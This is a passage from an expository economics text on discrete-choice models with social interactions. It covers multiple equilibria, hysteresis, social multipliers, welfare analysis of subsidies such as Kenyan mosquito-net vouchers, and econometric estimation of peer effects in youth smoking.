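| 0 | 45% | 40% |
| 5 | 61% | 29% |
| 10 | 93% | 11% |
| Eventually | 94% | 9% |

The middle equilibrium, at 42%, is a tipping point and corresponds to Schelling's critical mass. The share choosing +1 rises each round if it starts above this point and falls if it starts below. A population of 100 that starts exactly there is unlikely to stay, because random variation shifts the share by about five points in a typical round and the response curve then magnifies the shift.

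Stability is a property of the average choice, so individuals can still change their choices at equilibrium. If people draw new shocks every round, some switch in each direction while the average stays the same. If their shocks are permanent, the same people choose +1 each time, and nobody wants to switch given what everyone else is doing. Gordon and colleagues show that the two cases have the same aggregate equilibria in an infinite population, provided that the shocks have the same distribution and people respond to the observed average.

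The stability result covers only small disturbances. Blume analyses where a population spends most of its time when random shocks occasionally carry it from one outer equilibrium to the other.

### Jumps that do not reverse

The equilibria move as private incentives change. The table gives the share choosing +1 at each equilibrium for β = 1.5 and J = 1:

| Private utility h | Lower equilibrium | Tipping point | Upper equilibrium |
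|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 4% | none | none |
| −0.10 | 5% | 66% | 88% |
| −0.05 | 6% | 58% | 91% |
| 0 | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 42% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 34% | 95% |
| 0.14 | none | none | 96% |

At the lower equilibrium with h = 0.05, 9% of the population chooses +1. If a subsidy gradually raises h, this share rises to only 12% at h = 0.10 and to 21% as h approaches 0.138. At that point βh reaches the threshold of 0.208, and the lower equilibrium merges with the tipping point. Slightly above that value of h, both disappear, and the only remaining equilibrium has 96% choosing +1.

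When the subsidy ends and h returns to 0.05, the share is 94% rather than the original 9%, because the population stays on the upper branch. The population would return to the lower branch only if h fell below −0.138, where the upper equilibrium disappears. The share would then drop from 79% to 4%.

This path dependence is called hysteresis. Ostasiewicz, Tyc and colleagues, in *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions*, describe it as a closed loop in which the system passes through different states when a parameter slowly rises and when it falls again. They suggest it may help explain why groups are often slow to respond to threats and opportunities. In the example, a subsidy that doubled h from 0.05 to 0.10 would add only three percentage points and look like a failure, but a further increase of 0.04 would add more than 80.

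The subsidy also has to last long enough. Suppose that it raises h from 0.05 to 0.2 and that people expect each round's average choice to match the last round's. After seven rounds, 37% choose +1. If the subsidy ends then, the share falls back towards 9%, because the tipping point at the old incentive is 42%. After eight rounds, the share is 45%, and it keeps rising even if the subsidy ends.

A smaller push can take far longer. At h = 0.14, just beyond the threshold, the response curve is so close to the line of equal means that the share needs dozens of rounds to pass the place where the lower equilibrium used to be. If each round is a school year, even the eight rounds in the example would be longer than most pupils spend at the school. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (2021) argues that Brock and Durlauf's equilibrium solution is not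 enough, because many social and economic systems take too long to reach equilibrium for it to matter economically. A researcher who assumes that the data come from an equilibrium may also estimate the parameters badly. The paper instead derives how the probabilities evolve over time.

### The social multiplier

Away from the jumps, social influence still amplifies small changes in incentives. Let h rise by a small amount dh. If everyone's expectations stayed fixed, the mean choice would rise by

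β(1 − m²)dh.

This is the direct response. But when others change their behaviour, the social incentive changes too, by J times the change in the mean. The total change dm therefore satisfies

dm = β(1 − m²)(dh + J dm).

Collecting the dm terms gives

dm = β(1 − m²)dh/(1 − βJ(1 − m²)),

and dividing by the direct response leaves the social multiplier:

1/(1 − βJ(1 − m²)).

At the upper equilibrium of the example, βJ(1 − m²) is 0.32 and the multiplier is about 1.47. If a small subsidy directly causes an additional 1% of the population to switch, a further 0.32% switch in response to the higher average, then another 0.10%, and so on, for a total of 1.47%. At the lower equilibrium the multiplier is nearly 2, because fewer people there have a firm preference for the prevailing action. This multiplier grows without limit as h approaches the value at which the lower equilibrium disappears.

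The multiplier can be large even when there is only one equilibrium. If βJ = 0.8 and h = 0, the only equilibrium is an even split, and the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. This value applies only to small changes in h. With β = 0.8 and J = 1, raising h from 0 to 0.05 would move the share choosing +1 from 50% to 52% if people ignored one another. With social influence, the share rises to about 59.4%, an increase 4.7 times as large. The multiplier shrinks as the population moves away from an even split because fewer people remain close to indifferent.

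At the middle equilibrium the formula gives −2.15. The negative sign means that a stronger incentive to choose +1 lowers the tipping point, from 42% at h = 0.05 to 34% at h = 0.10. A subsidy for choosing +1 would still encourage that choice, because a population at the old tipping point would be above the new one and would move up.

### Other shocks and other forms of influence

The hyperbolic tangent, the exact threshold for h and the factor 1 − m² in the multiplier all come from the logistic distribution. To see what survives without it, let F(z) be the probability that the difference between the shocks, ε(−1) − ε(+1), is below z, and let f be the corresponding density. The equilibrium condition becomes

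m = 2F(2h + 2Jm) − 1.

The existence proof requires only that F be continuous. The slope of the response curve is now 4J f(2h + 2Jm), which replaces βJ(1 − m²) in the stability condition and the multiplier. As in the 0/1 model, if the slope exceeds 1 at the peak of the density, there is more than one equilibrium for some value of h.

The 0/1 thresholds of 4 for unit-precision logistic shocks and 2.5 for standard normal ones differ so much mainly because the logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8. When both distributions are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 for a fair comparison, Gordon and colleagues' formula gives thresholds of 2.21 for the logistic and 2.51 for the normal. The logistic threshold is lower because slightly more people are near the centre of that distribution, so a given rise in expectations changes more people's choices. In general, the model has a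 single equilibrium over a narrower range of social influence when the distribution is sharply peaked than when it is flatter with the same variance.

Any smooth density with a single peak gives at most three equilibria. The response curve gets steeper up to the peak of the density and flatter afterwards, so it is S-shaped and can cross a straight line at most three times. The tipping point and the jumps therefore do not depend on the logistic form. Uniform shocks, whose density has no single peak, produce a straight-line response.

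With several peaks there can be more equilibria. Ostasiewicz and colleagues, following earlier work by Levy, note that a density with n peaks allows up to 2n + 1. For example, let h = 0 and J = 1.5, and suppose that, before a logistic shock with β = 5, each person has an equal chance of a private push of 1 towards either action. Blume and Durlauf study the same structure by letting private utility take the values −1 and +1. The condition is

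m = ½tanh(5(1 + 1.5m)) + ½tanh(5(−1 + 1.5m)),

which has five solutions, at about 0, ±0.73 and ±0.99. The even split is now stable, because most people have a private push strong enough to keep them where they are when the population is divided. It takes a majority of about 87% to start winning over people whose push is the other way. There are two tipping points, one on each side, and a population can settle near unanimity in either direction or stay divided.

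The limit of three also depends on the straight line Jm. Suppose that people care little about a small majority but a great deal about near-unanimity, so that the interaction strength is Jm² and the social incentive is Jm³. With h = 0, J = 1 and β = 2.5, the equilibrium condition is

m = tanh(2.5m³).

The equation has five solutions, at about 0, ±0.71 and ±0.98, even though the shocks are logistic. The even split is again stable, whereas under the linear form with the same β and J it would be a tipping point. A researcher who saw one population evenly divided and another nearly unanimous could therefore reach different conclusions about how stable the even split was, depending on the assumed shape of social influence.

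### How much agents must know

People seem to need a lot of knowledge and calculation to form correct expectations. Blume and colleagues describe one interpretation in which the model is a game of incomplete information, where each person's shock is private and everyone knows how the shocks are distributed. The equilibrium is then a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning that each person does the best they can given correct beliefs about how other people's shocks affect their choices. To find the equilibrium, a pupil deciding whether to smoke would have to know h, J and β, solve the equation, and trust everyone else to do the same. When there are three solutions, even this would not be enough, since the equation does not determine which one the others expect.

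People can reach the same equilibria with much less knowledge. Ostasiewicz and colleagues assume that people see what others are doing but know nothing about the structure of the system or its equilibria. For a large population with Brock and Durlauf's utility, this leads to the same equation. People need equally little knowledge if they expect the last period's average to repeat. Their expectations may be wrong for many rounds, but the errors shrink as the population approaches a stable equilibrium. Under this rule, the starting point determines which equilibrium the population approaches.

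This defence works best when people face the same decision repeatedly, or can observe an earlier group that did. It is weaker for a new decision with no past behaviour to copy, and it assumes that people see the average accurately. Persistent misperception can greatly change the outcome. If everyone underestimates m by b, the response curve becomes tanh(β(h + J(m − b))), which is equivalent to reducing h by Jb.

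In the example, underestimating the share choosing +1 by 10 percentage points corresponds to b = 0.2 and lowers the effective h from 0.05 to −0.15. This is below the threshold of −0.138, so the upper equilibrium no longer exists. The share choosing +1 would fall from 94% to about 5%, and people would end up believing that nobody chose it. Overestimating the share by 5 points would instead raise the effective h to 0.15, remove the lower equilibrium and take the share to about 96%.

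## Welfare when the same choices hide different utilities

A population with β = 1.5, J = 1 and h = 0.05 can settle in an equilibrium where 94% choose +1 or in one where 9% do. Everyone has a slight private preference for +1 before the shocks, but some people draw shocks that favour −1. They are better off in the second equilibrium, because most others choose −1 too.

Under proportional spillovers, someone who follows the majority in both equilibria gets 0.936 plus the shock for +1 at the upper equilibrium, and 0.769 plus the shock for −1 at the lower one. This person prefers the lower equilibrium if the shock for −1 exceeds the shock for +1 by more than 0.167. People with much stronger shocks for −1 choose −1 in both equilibria and are 1.7 worse off when the majority chooses +1. Altogether, 44% of the population prefer the lower equilibrium, compared with 46% under the conformity effect.

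One outcome is Pareto superior to another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Once people know their shocks, neither equilibrium is Pareto superior to the other. Changing h or J would not change this, because logistic shocks have no upper limit, so a large enough population will always include people who strongly favour the less popular action.

### Ranking the equilibria before the shocks

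Before the shocks, everyone is in the same position, so Brock and Durlauf compare the utility that a person can expect at each equilibrium. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the better of the two actions under proportional spillovers is

(1/β) ln[exp(β(h + Jm)) + exp(−β(h + Jm))].

This is the log-sum formula. When h + Jm is zero, it equals ln(2)/β, or 0.46 in the example, which is the value of being able to choose the action with the better shock. When h + Jm is far from zero, the shocks rarely change the choice, and the formula is close to the absolute value of h + Jm.

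Expected utility therefore rises with the absolute value of h + Jm. In equilibrium m = tanh(β(h + Jm)), so an equilibrium with a larger majority is better. If h is positive, the largest majority is for +1. In an equilibrium with a negative mean, −a, h opposes the social incentive. If people expected +a instead, h would reinforce it and the resulting mean would exceed a, so the upper equilibrium must also lie above a. The best equilibrium is the one with the same sign as h, and when h is zero the two outer equilibria are equally good.

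In the example, expected utility is 0.975 at the upper equilibrium, 0.832 at the lower one and 0.470 at the tipping point. The conformity effect subtracts (J/2)(1 + m²) from each, which leaves 0.083, −0.003 and −0.042, so the ranking does not change.

How much weight this ranking deserves depends on whether the shocks are temporary or permanent. If people draw new shocks every week, each person's average utility over a year will be close to the expected value, so everyone has reason to prefer the upper equilibrium. If the shocks are permanent tastes, 44% of people will always be worse off there, and the ranking only describes what people would have chosen before learning their own tastes. The ranking also assumes that everyone has the same h and J. Volpe shows that there may be no broadly favourable equilibrium when some people want to differ from others.

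### A planner who counts the effect on others

Even the best equilibrium may be worse than what people could achieve by coordinating, because each person ignores the effect of their choice on everyone else. Under proportional spillovers, someone who switches from −1 to +1 raises the average that others face. Those who choose +1 gain and those who choose −1 lose, and the total effect on others is 2Jm. This equals the social part of the person's own incentive to switch. A planner who counts both effects therefore acts as if J were twice as large, and the planner's mean choice solves

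m = tanh(β(h + 2Jm)).

In the example, the best solution is m = 0.996, compared with 0.886 at the upper equilibrium. The share choosing +1 rises from 94% to 99.8%.

Under the conformity effect, a higher average choice m is closer to the people who choose +1 and further from those who choose −1. Each person choosing +1 gains in proportion to 1 − m, and each person choosing −1 loses in proportion to 1 + m. The sizes of the two groups are proportional to 1 + m and 1 − m respectively, so the total gain equals the total loss. A single switch therefore has no net effect on others, and the planner's condition is the same as the equilibrium equation. The planner picks the solution with the same sign as h, which is m = 0.886 in the example. The planner can improve welfare only by moving the population out of a worse equilibrium.

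The two forms can imply different social optima even when there is only one equilibrium. With β = 0.8, J = 1 and h = 0, people left to themselves split evenly between the two actions. The planner would keep that split under the conformity effect, but under proportional spillovers would have about 95% of people choose the same action, with either action equally good.

### The planner's random term

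Brock and Durlauf derive these equations from an unusual planning problem, in which the planner chooses a complete list of everyone's actions. Each possible list has its own random term, drawn independently from the distribution that leads to the logit rule. The planner picks the list with the highest sum of private utility, social utility and random term.

The problem is that this random term belongs to the planner and does not reflect anyone's tastes. If two lists of choices differ only in what one pupil does, only that pupil's shock should change, but in Brock and Durlauf's set-up the two lists have unrelated random terms. Because people's own shocks are part of their utility, it is not obvious that such a planner serves them.

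A direct calculation can settle the matter. Suppose the planner knows everyone's shocks and, for any mean m, assigns +1 to the people whose shocks favour it most. Average utility under proportional spillovers is then

hm + Jm² + H(m)/β,

where H(m) is the entropy of the choices:

H(m) = −[(1 + m)/2] ln[(1 + m)/2] − [(1 − m)/2] ln[(1 − m)/2].

Entropy is largest when the population splits evenly and zero when everyone makes the same choice. H(m)/β is the average benefit from matching people to the action their shocks favour. If everyone must choose +1, this benefit is zero. If the planner lets a few people choose −1, those whose shocks favour it most switch first. At a mean of m, the next person to switch has a shock for −1 that exceeds their shock for +1 by (2/β) artanh(m). Adding up these gains as m falls from 1 gives H(m)/β.

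The slope of H(m) is −artanh(m), so average utility is highest where

h + 2Jm = artanh(m)/β,

which is the planner's equation again. Under the conformity effect, the average penalty is (J/2)(1 − m²). Apart from a constant, the planner then maximises

hm + Jm²/2 + H(m)/β,

and the factor of 2 disappears. Brock and Durlauf's results are therefore right for a planner who respects people's own shocks.

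The device works only because the planner's random terms have an extreme-value distribution. In a population of I people, roughly exp(I × H(m)) lists of choices have mean m, and the largest of that many draws is about I × H(m)/β. This happens to match the total benefit from sorting people by their own shocks. If the planner's random terms were normal instead, the largest draw would grow only with the square root of I. It would become negligible per person in a large population, and the planner would make everyone choose +1. A planner who took account of people's own shocks would still let those with the strongest shocks towards −1 choose it, even if those shocks were normally distributed.

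### The same subsidy, opposite verdicts

Because the two forms of social utility lead to the same choices, a researcher who observes only choices cannot tell which planner is right. The table gives average utility in the example for several outcomes, including one in which a rule makes everyone choose +1.

| Outcome | Share choosing +1 | Proportional spillovers | Conformity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
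| Lower equilibrium | 9% | 0.832 | −0.003 |
| Upper equilibrium | 94% | 0.975 | 0.083 |
| Planner's choice under proportional spillovers | 99.8% | 1.051 | 0.056 |
| Compulsory +1 | 100% | 1.050 | 0.050 |

To raise the share from 94% to 99.8%, a permanent subsidy would have to add about 2 to the utility difference between the actions, roughly the effect on others that people ignore. Suppose utility is measured in money and an equal tax on everyone funds the subsidy, so the payments cancel on average. People behave identically under both forms of utility, but the subsidy raises average utility from 0.975 to 1.051 if the true form is proportional spillovers and lowers it from 0.083 to 0.056 if the true form is conformity.

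The welfare effect of compulsion also depends on which form the utility takes. Suppose +1 means wearing a helmet and a league makes helmets mandatory. With proportional spillovers, the rule would clearly raise welfare above its level in the upper equilibrium. Under the conformity effect, it would lower welfare, because the 6% who had strong reasons to go without a helmet would lose more than the others gained.

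The effect of a subsidy at the lower equilibrium also depends on its size. Doubling h from 0.05 to 0.10 is not enough to tip the population to the upper equilibrium. Under proportional spillovers, average utility falls from 0.832 to 0.778, because most people still choose −1 and now belong to a smaller majority. Under conformity, it falls very slightly. A subsidy large enough to tip the population eventually raises average utility under both forms, and can then end. Both forms rank the stable equilibria the same way, so choices are informative about a policy that moves a population from one to the other. Choices are much less informative about a policy that changes behaviour around a single equilibrium.

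*A Model of Addiction and Social Interactions* similarly argues that existing empirical estimates cannot support conclusions about welfare, or even show whether social interactions increase total demand. It also develops a way to distinguish two common forms of social interaction, using more information than a single round of choices provides.

### Why demand data give only bounds

In *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2024) develop methods for predicting demand for a subsidised good and the subsidy's effect on welfare. They measure welfare by compensating variation, the change in income that would return a household to the utility it had before the policy. Compensating variation is an amount of money, unlike Brock and Durlauf's expected utility, so a government can compare it with the cost of the subsidy.

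In an ordinary model of demand, choices contain all the information needed to calculate welfare changes. A price cut leaves the utility of not buying unchanged, so a researcher can set that utility to zero and measure everything else against it. With social interactions, a price cut raises the number of buyers, which may also change the utility of not buying, so the researcher can no longer use it as a fixed baseline.

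Suppose a household expects a share π of its village to buy. Its utility from buying includes the term α₁π, and its utility from not buying includes α₀π. The household's choice depends on the difference between the two utilities, so we can recover only α₁ − α₀ from the data. Brock and Durlauf's proportional spillovers correspond to α₁ = −α₀, where a rise in π helps buyers as much as it hurts non-buyers.

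Bhattacharya and colleagues illustrate the problem with insecticide-treated mosquito nets. Households may want to do what their neighbours do, or learn about the benefits of nets from them. They may fear that the neighbours' nets will deflect mosquitoes towards anyone unprotected. They may also choose to go without a net if other people's nets reduce malaria in the whole village. The first three mechanisms make a household more likely to buy when others do and the last makes it less likely, but the data show only their combined effect.

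Suppose a subsidy raises the share of households that buy a mosquito net by 15 percentage points, and this increase raises the value of having a net, relative to having none, by 30 shillings. Demand is the same whatever the source of the 30 shillings, but the welfare effects differ. If the whole effect comes from conformity or learning that benefits buyers, a household that buys both before and after the subsidy gains 30 shillings from the change in its neighbours' behaviour, and a household that never buys loses nothing. If the whole effect comes from fear of mosquitoes deflected by neighbours' nets, the household that always buys gains nothing from the change, and the household that never buys loses 30 shillings.

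These two extremes give the upper and lower bounds on welfare when α₁ ≥ 0 and α₀ ≤ 0. The bounds are further apart when social influence is stronger and when the policy changes the number of buyers by more. The researcher can reduce them to a single number by assuming that the effects on buyers and non-buyers are equal and opposite, or that one of them is zero, but cannot test any of these assumptions with data on choices.

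The range of possible welfare gains is wider if non-buyers can also benefit from their neighbours' nets. Adding the same amount to α₁ and α₀ leaves every choice unchanged, as the level term did in the two-person games, but makes each additional buyer more valuable to everyone. The welfare gain then has a lower bound but no upper bound. Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that α₁ is not negative because they think it reasonable that a buyer is never worse off when others buy. They do not infer this from the data, and without the assumption, subtracting the same amount from both α₁ and α₀ would remove the lower bound too.

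### Mosquito nets in Kenya

The data come from a 2007 experiment in eleven villages in western Kenya, where malaria is present all year. *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) used the experiment to study whether a temporary subsidy makes people more or less willing to pay for a bed net later. The researchers listed 150 to 200 households in each village from school registers and randomly assigned each household a price. The 22 prices ranged from zero to 300 Kenyan shillings. After a survey interview, each household received a voucher for one long-lasting net at its assigned price, valid for three months at local shops.

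Because the prices were random, comparing demand across households that faced different prices shows the effect of price. Social influence is harder to estimate because all households in a village face the same average level of purchases. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore have to compare villages, and they allow for unobserved differences between villages by assuming that those differences are related to the villages' average characteristics.

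They find that households were more likely to buy where a larger share of the village did. In a probit model, which assumes normally distributed shocks, the coefficient on that share is 2.2. This is below the threshold of about 2.5 at which several equilibria become possible, and they found only one equilibrium in each village. But when they tested their method on simulated data from ten villages with a true coefficient of 2, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.74. With an error of that size, the true coefficient for the real villages could be above the threshold.

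The paper then considers a hypothetical subsidy. Every household initially faces a price of 250 shillings, and the subsidy cuts this to 50 shillings for households with wealth below 8,000 shillings, about 27% of the total. At the original price, hardly anyone buys. With the subsidy, the predicted share of buyers is around 15% in nine of the villages and higher in the other two. Social influence nearly doubles demand among ineligible households, although from a very low level.

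A model without social influence values the subsidy at 52.6 shillings for each eligible household. Everyone else faces an unchanged price, so the model assigns them no gain. The average gain across all households is about 14 shillings.

With social influence, the main uncertainty is the effect on the other 73%. Most of them still do not buy a net, and if they fear deflected mosquitoes, they are worse off, possibly much worse off, because more of their neighbours now have nets. If social influence benefits only buyers, the ineligible households gain slightly, because a few of them buy a net even at the full price. When Bhattacharya and colleagues also allow for benefits to non-buyers, the bounds on the net gain include both negative and positive values. So do the bounds on the deadweight loss, which is the cost of the subsidy minus the net gain. The demand estimates therefore do not establish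 whether the subsidy is worth more than it costs.

It is also hard to decide what should count as a loss. According to the medical research that the paper cites, nets reduce malaria for the village as a whole. A household may fear its neighbours' nets because it does not consider that deflected mosquitoes are less likely to carry the parasite. Compensating variation would record this fear as a loss even if the household's risk of malaria had fallen, so a health ministry might reasonably prefer to count infections.

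Predicting demand avoids these problems because it depends only on α₁ − α₀. Accounting for social influence changes the forecast in a way that matters for choosing a policy. A model without social influence implicitly assumes an average level of purchases by neighbours, so it predicts too many buyers when only a small part of the population is eligible and too few when most people are. Extending eligibility from 40% to 60% of households would thus increase purchases by more than such a model suggests, partly because more of the ineligible households would buy too.

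Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest narrowing the bounds on welfare by asking people why they made their choices. For example, a survey could ask households without nets whether they believe their neighbours' nets put them at greater risk. The answers might be unreliable, but they would provide some evidence about the effect on non-buyers, which cannot be learned from purchases alone.

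## Agents who know one another's actual choices

In Brock and Durlauf's model, people respond to the average choice they expect from others. This assumption suits a household that decides whether to buy a mosquito net without knowing what most of the village will do. Two best friends, however, can each see whether the other smokes. Economists usually treat such cases as games of complete information, in which every player knows everyone's preference shocks but the researcher does not.

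Under complete information, each draw of the shocks creates a separate game. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each person best responds to what the others actually do. This differs from the equilibrium under incomplete information, which is a mean choice for the whole distribution of shocks.

### Two friends

Suppose two friends have h = 0, J = 1 and β = 1.5. For each friend, let d be the difference between the shocks, ε(−1) − ε(+1), so that a high d favours −1. Leaving the shocks aside, a friend's utility from +1 minus the utility from −1 is 2 if the other friend chooses +1, and −2 if the other chooses −1. A friend whose d is below −2 therefore chooses +1 whatever the other does, and one whose d is above 2 always chooses −1. A friend whose d is between −2 and 2 copies the other.

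With logistic shocks, d lies between −2 and 2 with probability tanh(βJ), or 0.905. Both friends are in this range in 0.905² of draws, or about 82%, and (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) are then both Nash equilibria. The other draws have only one equilibrium. In 8.8% of all draws it is (+1, +1), and in another 8.8% it is (−1, −1), because at least one friend has a strong preference and the other shares it or follows. In the remaining 0.45%, the friends make different choices because their shocks push them strongly in opposite directions.

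If the friends had to rely on expectations, they would disagree much more often. With the same parameters, in the upper equilibrium under incomplete information, each friend independently chooses +1 with probability 0.93, so they make different choices about 13% of the time. In almost all of these cases, at least one friend would want to switch after seeing what the other did. Kline and Tamer (2017), in *Econometric Analysis of Models with Social Interactions*, point out that no one would want to switch in a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium under complete information, so it may approximate the end point of a long process of adjustment.

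Complete information also removes the threshold for multiple equilibria. Under incomplete information with logistic shocks, several equilibria can exist only if βJ exceeds 1. For the two friends, the probability of a draw with two equilibria is tanh²(βJ), which is positive whenever J is. This probability is small when influence is weak (about 2% for J = 0.1), because few people are close enough to indifference for a friend's choice to change their own.

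### Larger groups

If influence is positive, a larger group has at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which nobody randomises. If everyone starts at −1 and people switch to +1 whenever they prefer it given the others' current choices, the switching stops at the equilibrium with the fewest people choosing +1. The reverse process, starting with everyone at +1, leads to the equilibrium with the most.

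Granovetter's riot follows the upward path. In his second crowd, where nobody has a threshold of 1, the process stops after one broken window. A riot of all 100 people would also be an equilibrium, since each person would see 99 others rioting and nobody's threshold is higher than that. The crowd doesn't reach that equilibrium because it starts with nobody rioting.

If the 20 pupils in a school class all influence one another equally, there can be as many as 11 equilibria. The number of smokers can range from 0 to 20, but two equilibria can never differ by a single smoker. If 7 pupils smoked in one equilibrium and 8 in another, the additional smoker would face the same 7 smokers in both cases but would have to smoke in one and not in the other.

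In a very large group where everyone counts equally, it makes little difference whether people know the shocks. The shares of people with different shocks are close to their probabilities, so the actual average can settle near the same values as the expected average. In the usual example with h = 0.05, there would be equilibria with about 94% and about 9% choosing +1. Whether people know the shocks still matters when each person cares about only a few others, even in a large school.

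Kline and Tamer consider complete information more realistic for small groups, and incomplete information more realistic for large groups of relatively anonymous people. A teenager may know that a close friend hates the taste of cigarettes, but can hardly know the tastes of everyone in a school of a thousand. The type of behaviour also matters, since friends can see each other smoke and adjust, whereas members of a small jury voting by secret ballot may know one another well and still have to guess how the others will vote.

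### When influence runs in opposite directions

Suppose the first friend wants to match the second, but the second wants to be different, so J is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. If both values of d lie between −2 and 2, no pair of choices is stable. When both choose +1, the second friend switches to −1. The first follows, the second switches back to +1, and the first follows again. With β = 1.5, no pair is stable in 82% of draws, the same share that had two equilibria when both friends wanted to match.

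An equilibrium still exists if the friends can randomise. When neither has a shock that favours either action, each chooses +1 with probability one half, which leaves the other friend indifferent between the two actions. Under incomplete information, the same pair has exactly one equilibrium, in which each friend expects the other to be equally likely to choose either action. Neither has to randomise deliberately, because the private shocks make each friend's choice unpredictable to the other.

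When people randomise, their actual choices may not be best responses to each other. Kline and Tamer illustrate this with a decision about immunisation. Suppose that avoiding a disease adds 3 to the utility of each of two people, getting immunised reduces a person's own utility by 1, and one immunised person is enough to protect both. In each of the two pure equilibria, exactly one person gets immunised. In the mixed equilibrium, each gets immunised with probability two-thirds, so there is a one-in-nine chance that neither is protected.

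Even if neither person randomises, both people may go unimmunised because each reasonably believes that the other will get immunised. A researcher who assumed a pure Nash equilibrium would take this outcome as evidence that neither thought immunisation worthwhile, when both had guessed wrong about what the other would do.

### Why there is no single likelihood

Researchers often estimate a model by finding the parameters that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices given those parameters. The model of the two friends who want to match has no single likelihood, because in 82% of draws the shocks allow two outcomes and the model doesn't determine which one occurs. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete and distinguishes it from an incoherent one. A model is usually called incoherent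 if some shocks allow no outcome, as with the mismatched friends if neither can randomise.

One way to complete the model is to add a selection rule, which gives the probability of each equilibrium when there are several. The table shows what three simple rules imply for the two friends who want to match.

| Equilibrium selected | Both choose +1 | Both choose −1 | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
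| Always the lowest | 8.8% | 90.7% | 0.45% |
| Always the highest | 90.7% | 8.8% | 0.45% |
| Each equally likely | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.45% |

The choice of rule can greatly change the estimates. Suppose a researcher knows that β = 1.5 and J = 1, and observes that both friends choose +1 in 90.7% of pairs. If friends always settle on the highest equilibrium, h is 0, meaning they have no private preference. If they always settle on the lowest, h must be about 1.28, at which 98% of people would choose +1 even if they ignored each other.

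Tamer shows that one can estimate the parameters of a two-person game without a selection rule. The share of pairs making different choices helps because it is the same under every rule. Kline and Tamer describe another source of information, a variable that affects only one friend's private utility and is sometimes strong enough to settle that friend's choice. The other friend then faces an ordinary individual decision. In the example, 95% of people would choose +1 when their friend was certain to do so, and 5% when their friend was certain not to. The log odds differ by 6, which equals 4βJ, so the comparison gives the strength of influence. However, variables that strong are rare in survey data.

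### Teenagers, classmates and close friends

The best-known attempts to estimate these models date from the 2000s and mostly concern teenagers. Soetevent and Kooreman (2007), in *A discrete-choice model with social interactions*, studied pupils in almost 500 classes from 70 schools. They assumed that the Nash equilibria in a class were equally likely and estimated the resulting likelihood by simulation. If a draw of the shocks allows four equilibria and one matches the class's observed choices, the draw counts as a quarter of a match.

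In their main model, Soetevent and Kooreman found strong social influence on truancy and somewhat weaker influence on smoking and on owning a mobile phone or a moped. They found no sign of it in whether pupils asked their parents' permission before buying things. Pupils generally influenced classmates of their own gender much more than those of the other. But when the model allowed for unobserved differences between schools, only the effect on truancy among pupils of the same gender remained statistically significant. Much of the apparent influence on smoking may therefore have come from other things that pupils in a school had in common, although comparing only classes within the same school also leaves less variation for detecting a real effect.

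The assumption that all equilibria are equally likely has no particular behavioural basis. A class in which nobody has ever smoked seems more likely to stay that way than to jump to an equilibrium where half the pupils smoke. Krauth (2004), in *Simulation-based estimation of peer effects*, compared three rules, under which a group settles always on its lowest equilibrium, always on its highest, or on any of its equilibria with equal probability.

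He also showed how to do without a rule. The probability of an observed set of choices must be at least the probability that it is the only equilibrium, and at most the probability that it is an equilibrium at all. For two friends who both choose +1 in the example, it lies between 8.8% and 90.7%. Each set of parameters has a lowest and a highest possible likelihood. Krauth finds the parameters whose lowest likelihood is greatest, and rules out any others whose highest likelihood is below that value. The remaining range of parameters is narrow when influence is weak, because few draws then have more than one equilibrium, but it can be too wide to be useful when influence is strong.

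Krauth's model also allows for friends who resemble each other in ways that a survey does not record. His main assumption is that friends are as similar in their unobserved characteristics as in their observed ones. This would hold on average if the survey had recorded a random selection of everything relevant to smoking. If people choose friends mainly by traits that researchers can observe, the assumption overstates the unobserved similarity, so the estimate of peer influence is a lower bound. In *Structural Estimation of Peer Effects in Youth Smoking* (2005), he finds that close friends' smoking mattered substantially less in Canada, California and the United States as a whole than earlier studies had generally found.

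A more basic difficulty is that far fewer young people in Krauth's data said that they smoked than one would expect from their reports about their four best friends. Since the friends come from the same population, the respondents must have been understating their own smoking, overstating their friends', or both. Krauth's method can correct for this by assuming that respondents describe their friends accurately and that some smokers deny smoking. If teenagers instead exaggerate how many of their friends smoke, the correction goes in the wrong direction.

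Card and Giuliano (2013), in *Peer Effects and Multiple Equilibria in the Risky Behavior of Friends*, studied pairs of best friends in an American survey of adolescents. For each of four behaviours (having sex, smoking, using marijuana and playing truant), they selected friends who had not yet started and modelled what each pair did next. They estimated some versions of the model with a simple rule for selecting an equilibrium and others that left the selection open. Best-friend pairs are one of the most plausible settings for complete information, and with only two people the number of equilibria stays manageable.

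### Responding to choices one at a time

Nakajima (2007), in *Measuring Peer Effects on Youth Smoking Behavior*, avoided the problem of selection by having pupils reconsider smoking one at a time. Each pupil responds to what the others are currently doing and draws a new shock each time, which is a version of the logit revision process. Pupils don't need to know anyone else's shocks, because they can see the others' choices. Over time the group moves among all combinations of smokers and non-smokers, spending a definite share of its time in each, and Nakajima used these shares as the likelihood. With h = 0, J = 1 and β = 1.5, two friends both smoke 47.6% of the time, both abstain 47.6% of the time, and make different choices 4.7% of the time.

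Nakajima used data from the 2000 National Youth Tobacco Survey of American middle and high schools, treating pupils in the same school as a peer group. He found positive and highly significant peer effects, which were stronger within a gender or race than between them. Middle-school pupils were more susceptible to peer influence than high-school pupils, perhaps because some of the older ones were already addicted. In simulations, a 10% increase in the cigarette tax reduced youth smoking by about 2%, and peer influence made the effect of a tax more than 1.5 times as large.

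These effects remained after Nakajima allowed for unobserved differences between counties. But schools in the same county can also differ in ways that the survey misses, such as how strictly teachers enforce a smoking ban. Such differences make smoking rates vary more from school to school, as stronger peer influence does. Soetevent and Kooreman's comparison within schools controls for them more strictly, which may help to explain why they found so little influence on smoking. Nakajima's method also requires the schools to have followed the same process long enough that their starting points no longer matter. And it can recover only the average of boys' influence on girls and girls' influence on boys, because the likelihood is the same however the total is divided between the two.

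### Inferring which equilibrium a school is in

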